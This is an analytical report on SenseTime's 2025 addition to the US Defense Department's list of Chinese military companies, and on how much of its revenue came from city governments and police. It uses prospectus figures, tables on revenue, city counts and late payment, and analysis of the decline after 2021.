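In January 2025 the US Defense Department added SenseTime to its list of "Chinese military companies", usually called the 1260H list after the section of the law that requires it. *New Year, Updated List* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, dates this to 2 January, while TechNode's *US Defense Department adds Tencent, CATL, SenseTime, and CloudWalk to military list* (2025) gives 6 January. A later government notice says that the government announced the list on 7 January. Most likely officials approved the list on 2 January and made it public on 6 and 7 January.

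Crowell & Moring describes the list as primarily a "name and shame" measure, though it also affects research funding and companies that supply the Defense Department. A direct ban came later, in a 2024 law that forbids the department to deal with the listed companies from June 2026, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech companies Tencent, CATL and others protest US listings*. SenseTime called the decision baseless and said it would not affect operations. The second claim is plausible, since a company that sells video software to Chinese cities is unlikely to have had much business with the Pentagon.

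SenseTime was still on the list when the department reissued it on 10 June 2026 with ten organisations removed. The department had announced an almost identical version on 13 February and then withdrawn it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives the grounds for each listing. For SenseTime, these are an indirect affiliation with the commission that supervises China's state-owned companies and an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The notice does not explain what either affiliation consists of. A state fund under China's internet regulator holds a special stake in SenseTime, but that regulator is not one of the two bodies named in the notice.

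Alibaba and Baidu are on the list for the same two reasons. The department cites links to the security forces when it believes it has found them, as with the surveillance company NetPosa, and it accuses Yitu of an indirect affiliation with the Chinese army. It makes neither accusation against SenseTime and does not mention Xinjiang, so this listing is not evidence that SenseTime helped the police track Uyghurs.

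## How much of SenseTime's revenue came from cities and police

Sales to cities, which SenseTime reported as Smart City, made up almost half of its revenue in 2021 and less than a tenth in 2023. There is no known figure for sales to police alone, so any estimate of them has to start from the Smart City numbers.

### What a city pays for

In the financial chapter of its 2021 prospectus, SenseTime says it charges licence fees for SenseFoundry and, to a lesser extent, subscription fees. It also sells hardware with its software built in. The price depends on the number and complexity of the AI models, the number of cameras and other devices they serve, the computing power they need, and the cost of installation and maintenance. A contract may include upgrades and maintenance, usually for one to five years.

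SenseTime sells to cities mainly through system integrators. But when it manages a contract itself and integrates the hardware, it counts the full price as revenue, so its Smart City revenue includes equipment that other companies made. Across the group, hardware and subcontractor costs equaled 41 percent of revenue in 2018 and 26 percent in 2020.

SenseTime generally records the revenue when the customer accepts the system, even if the customer has not paid. It also sometimes bought extra products and services for customers and waited for them to pay it back. Its "other receivables", which are mostly these debts, rose from RMB 115 million at the end of 2018 to RMB 2,248 million a year later. These figures cover all kinds of customers, not just cities. In 2020, SenseTime decided to make fewer such purchases.

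### Revenue and city counts

The prospectus gives Smart City revenue only up to June 2021. EqualOcean's *China’s AI Giant SenseTime Posts 2021 Revenue of CNY 4.7 Bn* gives RMB 2.14 billion (about $307 million) for all of 2021, and the brokerage Futu reported RMB 1.096 billion for 2022. In its 2023 results, SenseTime said only that Smart City's share of revenue had dropped below 10 percent.

| Period | Group revenue (RMB million) | Smart City revenue (RMB million) | Smart City share | Cities served at end of period |
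|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,853 | 530 | 29% | 21 |
| 2019 | 3,027 | 1,271 | 42% | 47 |
| 2020 | 3,446 | 1,369 | 40% | 94 |
| First half of 2021 | 1,652 | 786 | 48% | 119 |
| 2021 | 4,700 | about 2,140 | 46% | 140 |
| 2022 | 3,809 | 1,096 | 29% | 162 |
| 2023 | 3,406 | under 341 | under 10% | not known |
| 2024 | 3,772 | not reported | not reported | not known |
| 2025 | 5,015 | not reported | not reported | "nearly 200" |

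The number of cities is a poor guide to sales. It doubled in 2020 while Smart City revenue rose 8 percent, and rose 16 percent in 2022 while revenue halved. Average revenue per city fell from about RMB 25 million in 2018 to 15 million in 2021 and 7 million in 2022. SenseTime probably keeps counting a city after its main purchase, so the "nearly 200" cities it claimed in 2025 may include many that were spending little.

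At the end of 2021, SenseTime said that 15 of the 140 cities had more than ten million people, and named Shanghai and Shenzhen as examples. This is consistent with identifying those two as City A and City C in the prospectus.

Almost all Smart City revenue came from mainland China. Four of the 119 cities served in June 2021 were abroad, in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. In the first half of that year the entire group earned only RMB 36 million in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Hong Kong, so at least 95 percent of Smart City revenue must have come from the mainland. SenseTime attributes part of the segment's growth in 2020 to overseas markets "such as Southeast Asia", but the group's revenue from that region fell by a quarter that year, so any growth abroad more likely came from the Middle East.

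SenseTime was the biggest supplier in a crowded market. In the summary of its prospectus, it cites an estimate by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that it had 12 percent of the Chinese market for city management software based on computer vision in 2020. Its share of all computer vision software in China was 11 percent. Other companies made the remaining 88 percent of sales to cities, so a police force that SenseTime turned away would have had many other suppliers to choose from.

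### The fall after 2021

Smart City brought in RMB 786 million in the first six months of 2021, or 131 million a month. In all of 2023 it brought in less than RMB 341 million, or at most about 28 million a month. The monthly average fell by at least 78 percent.

Between 2021 and 2023, SenseTime's annual revenue fell by about RMB 1.3 billion, while its Smart City revenue fell by at least RMB 1.8 billion. Annual revenue from its other businesses must therefore have grown by at least RMB 500 million in total.

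#### Sanctions

American sanctions are the weakest explanation. Smart City revenue grew for two years after the United States added SenseTime to the Entity List in October 2019, rising 56.5 percent in 2021. Chinese local governments had little reason to avoid a supplier because the US government disapproved of it.

The investment ban of December 2021 fits the timing better, since revenue halved the next year, but it did not stop customers from buying. SenseTime was also not short of money. It had about RMB 16 billion in cash and term deposits at the end of October 2021, before it raised more by listing in Hong Kong. A shortage of American chips would also have hurt SenseTime's generative AI business, which needs far more computing power than most city systems, but that business grew quickly.

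#### A change of strategy

SenseTime describes the decline as its own choice. It said in its results for 2022 that it had "strategically adjusted its income mix" (SenseTime, 2022), and a year later it welcomed its reduced reliance on Smart City. The Bamboo Works' *SenseTime's loss widens despite cost controls* agrees, attributing a 41 percent fall in core AI revenue in 2023 mainly to the company's decision to focus on generative AI over smart cities.

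Pandaily's *SenseTime Shrinks Urban Security Unit, Increases Investment in Smart Cars* cites a September 2022 report by the Chinese news outlet LatePost that SenseTime had cut its smart city and security team by more than 20 percent. Group revenue had already fallen 14 percent in the first half of 2022, according to SenseTime's interim results. Most of that year's decline must have happened before ChatGPT set off the rush into generative AI, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of November.

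SenseTime had also bought extra stock in 2020, partly because it expected cities to order more. By the end of October 2021, it had used or sold only 12.5 percent of the inventory it held in June. That figure covers the whole group, but it suggests SenseTime was waiting for orders rather than turning them away.

#### Late payment

Cities were very slow to pay. The prospectus separates Smart City customers from the rest, in both the money they owed and the average time SenseTime waited for it:

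| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | First half of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owed by Smart City customers at end of period (RMB million) | 491 | 1,304 | 2,114 | 2,165 |
| Owed by other customers at end of period (RMB million) | 738 | 1,100 | 1,025 | 977 |
| Average wait, Smart City (days) | 203 | 258 | 456 | 490 |
| Average wait, other customers (days) | 138 | 191 | 187 | 208 |

These amounts are net of a provision for debts SenseTime did not expect to collect. By June 2021 Smart City customers owed more than the segment's revenue for the previous 12 months, which was about RMB 1.9 billion. Over the next four months they paid 3.4 percent of the debt, while other customers paid 21.1 percent of theirs. At that rate Smart City customers would have needed almost ten years to pay in full, although the actual time may be shorter if they make most of their payments at the end of the year.

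SenseTime blamed the public sector's slow approval procedures and the pandemic, which had diverted city budgets. Its directors saw a "relatively low" risk of not recovering debts more than a year old.

That was far too optimistic. The provision, which covers all customers, grew from RMB 785 million in June 2021 to RMB 4,582 million at the end of 2024, when it equalled 66 percent of everything customers owed. About 80 percent of the money owed came from sales made in 2022 or earlier.

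SenseTime no longer reports Smart City customers' debts separately, so their share of its bad debts can only be roughly estimated. In June 2021, these customers accounted for 69 percent of the net amount owed to the company. If they accounted for the same share of its provision for bad debts at the end of 2024, SenseTime expected about RMB 3.2 billion of their debts to go unpaid, roughly half the Smart City revenue it reported from 2018 to 2022. The true share could well be higher, since these customers were the slowest to pay.

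In its 2025 annual report, SenseTime says that collecting old debts remains "challenging" because some customers, especially those in or exposed to the public sector, face budget constraints. Debts from 2022 and earlier fell by about RMB 2.2 billion during 2025, which the company credits to better collection. However, its provision for bad debts also fell by RMB 1.2 billion, even though SenseTime recorded a further net impairment loss that year, which would normally raise the provision. This suggests that much of the old debt disappeared because SenseTime wrote it off or because subsidiaries left the group's accounts, rather than because customers paid.

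The improvement has nearly stopped since then. In June 2026 customers still owed RMB 3.26 billion from sales made more than three years earlier, only slightly less than they had owed on such sales six months before, according to SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

SenseTime records a sale before the customer pays, so late payment affects revenue only through later decisions. A city short of money orders less, and a supplier that has waited 490 days to be paid becomes more careful about the next contract. The fall in 2022 probably came from both, made worse by the pandemic. Revenue from SenseTime's business customers also dropped by 25 percent that year, so weak demand was not confined to cities. SenseTime's *Interim Report 2025* (2025) describes an "industry-wide adjustment" in computer vision, which suggests that the decline was not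 simply the company's own choice.

SenseTime did change its strategy, but mostly because customers could not or would not pay. The change matters more for 2023, when the company had generative AI to sell instead.

### Why Smart City revenue is not police revenue

According to SenseTime's prospectus, the end users of Smart City are "primarily municipal governments and their departments". Municipal departments include public security bureaus as well as those that collect rubbish, manage traffic and respond to floods. SenseTime does not break down the revenue by department.

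Pandaily, by contrast, describes the unit's main business as providing security systems for the government, and calls the whole RMB 2.14 billion "security business revenue". That label is too broad, because the segment also included the services involving bicycles and manhole covers mentioned in the prospectus, though the prospectus probably understates the police share. If police accounted for half of Smart City sales in 2021, which is only an assumption, they would have provided about 23 percent of group revenue.

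SenseTime may also have received some police money outside this segment, through the security firms that used its technology. The company does not explain where it counted its sales to those firms.

In 2018 Xu Li said that 30 percent of SenseTime's clients were government-related. Jeffrey Ding, a researcher on Chinese AI then at Oxford, thought the true figure was likely much higher. The prospectus allows a comparison with the government-related share of revenue, which can be very different from the share of clients.

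SenseTime had 732 customers in 2018. Of these, 539 belonged to Smart Business, 126 to Smart Life (mainly phones and apps) and nine to Smart Auto. If no customer belonged to two segments, Smart City had

732 − 539 − 126 − 9 = 58 customers,

or 8 percent of the total. They provided 29 percent of revenue, and each spent on average about RMB 9.1 million, against 2.0 million for other customers.

Xu's figure of 30 percent for government-related clients is far above Smart City's share of customers but very close to its share of revenue. Xu may have meant revenue, or may have included state-owned companies and other clients outside Smart City. If 30 percent of clients were government-related and spent as much on average as Smart City customers, they would have provided about two-thirds of revenue.

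Ding's suspicion is hard to confirm for 2018 if it referred to revenue from city governments, because the Smart City share that year was 29 percent, almost exactly the figure Xu gave. It would fit a wider definition that included state-owned companies and police systems sold by other firms. It also became more plausible in 2019, when the Smart City share rose to 42 percent.

### What the accounts reveal now

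SenseTime no longer reports Smart City revenue separately. It now divides revenue into Generative AI, Computer Vision (which it also calls Vision AI) and "X Businesses", a group of ventures that includes healthcare, home robots and retail.

| Revenue (RMB million) | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 2,404 | 3,630 | 2,327 |
| Computer Vision | 1,047 | 1,083 | 497 |
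| X Businesses | 321 | 302 | 87 |
| Computer Vision as share of total | 27.8% | 21.6% | 17.1% |

Computer Vision combines sales to cities with sales to companies, in China and abroad. SenseTime says the business covers more than 20 countries and regions and has served over 4,500 customers. Customers who had bought in the previous year provided 67 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. SenseTime also moved some units from Computer Vision to X Businesses (SenseTime, 2025), so Computer Vision is not the sum of the old Smart City and Smart Business segments.

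SenseTime's sales to cities can't be separated from its other revenue. The notes to the 2026 interim accounts give no results by operating segment, on the grounds that the directors review the group as a whole. They give revenue by region but don't divide it by product. For example, Southeast Asian revenue rose from RMB 21 million to RMB 220 million in a year. Some of that may have come from city governments, but it could equally have come from companies or from generative AI.

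SenseTime also cites the research firm IDC, which ranked it first in China's vision AI market in 2025 for the tenth year in a row. The ranking covers business customers as well as cities, so SenseTime could stay first while selling much less to the police.

Revenue from the Computer Vision line gives a rough upper limit on city spending. Even if cities had bought everything in that line, they would have spent about half as much in 2025 as in 2021. The limit is rough because SenseTime also lists government among the customers for its generative AI services, so a city's purchase of an AI agent may now be counted there. Most Computer Vision revenue may come from other customers, so its growth of 3.4 percent in 2025 and 13.9 percent in the first half of 2026 is not evidence that police or city sales have recovered.
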